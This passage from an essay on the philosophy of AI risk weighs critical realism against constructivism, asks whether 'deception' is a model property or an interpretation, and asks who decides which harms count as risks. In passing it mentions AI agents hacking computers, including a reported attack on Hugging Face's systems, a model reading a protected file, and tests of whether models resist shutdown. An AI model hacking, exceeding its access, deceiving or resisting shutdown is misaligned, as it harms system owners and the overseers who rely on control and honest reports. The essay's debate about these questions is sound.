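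People who fear AI sometimes make the opposite argument, that the history of the idea does not matter because the danger is real. This is correct about some questions. If a model can break into a hospital's computers, the engineers who repair them do not need to know who first wrote about superintelligence. But the argument is wrong as a general rule, because what people write about AI can affect how later models behave, as Tice and colleagues found. The history also helps explain why researchers have tested for some dangers and neglected others. And in many disputes, people disagree about whether the danger is real. Someone who says it is may have good evidence that models can hack, but none that they would resist being switched off.

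A constructivist may say that any description of a model's powers is also a construction, and critical realists agree. Bhaskar wrote that every science must construct its own object in thought, and he denied only that this makes the real object a construction too. A realist can reply in the same way about AISI's tests, where people made the standard of success but not the model's ability to meet it.

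A form of the argument that is harder to answer is that deciding which parts of a claim are descriptions and which are the thing described is itself a human judgement. Edwards and colleagues point out that realists draw this line in different places, with some treating quarks as part of language and others treating them as real objects, like rocks. Similarly, an AI engineer may regard "deception" as a property of a model that tests reveal, while a critic regards it as an interpretation of the model's outputs. Both can accept Bhaskar's distinction and use it to support their own view.

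Sayer partly answers this by remarking that people cannot draw a sharp line between night and day either, yet seldom have trouble telling them apart. Reading a protected file is clearly something a model does, and "superintelligence" is clearly a concept. Deception, like twilight, falls in between. In this case the distinction helps the engineer and the critic state their disagreement more clearly, but to settle it they will have to agree on what "deception" means and then look at what the model does. As Bhaskar observed, people cannot measure meanings and can only understand them, so they will need discussion as well as experiments.

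### Which harms to call risks, and who decides

Much of the quarrel over AI risk is about what people ought to care about. Writers often use "AI risk" to mean only catastrophe, and call wrongful arrests and wage theft something else. That usage is a choice, and it affects which problems seem to belong to the subject. Critics who want the term to cover present harms can accept everything engineers say about models. Hacking observes that people who call something exploitation are often trying to change how others see it more than to describe it. Many people who argue over the word "risk" are doing the same.

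Suppose two officials agree that an AI model will lead to about a thousand wrongful arrests next year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 100. One official wants to spend the whole budget on preventing the disaster, because nobody could undo it. The other wants to spend it on preventing the arrests, because they are nearly certain and fall mostly on people with little power. The officials already agree about the model and about the history of AI risk talk, so separating the two does not help them decide how to spend the budget.

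A realist definition of risk can still depend on values. Rosa placed risks in the world, but he defined them as situations in which something people value is at stake. Whether a power cut threatens a hospital is a question of fact. Calling it a risk also implies that the patients matter. That is uncontroversial, but people disagree about how much weight to give animals, future generations or the survival of a language.

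Critical realists may object to separating facts and values so sharply. According to Dean and colleagues, Bhaskar rejected the strict division because he thought that explaining a false belief could justify criticising its source. This reasoning could apply to an AI company that misled the public about its safety tests, but it does not help the two officials, because neither believes anything false. Dean and colleagues also mention the hope that science can reveal the conditions in which people flourish. Even if it did, people would still have to decide how much of one person's flourishing to risk for the sake of another's.

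They would also have to decide who makes that choice. Hugging Face, whose computers the agents attacked, had no say in OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests in July 2026. Better measurements of the agents' abilities might have changed that decision, but would not have shown whether the company was entitled to make it alone.
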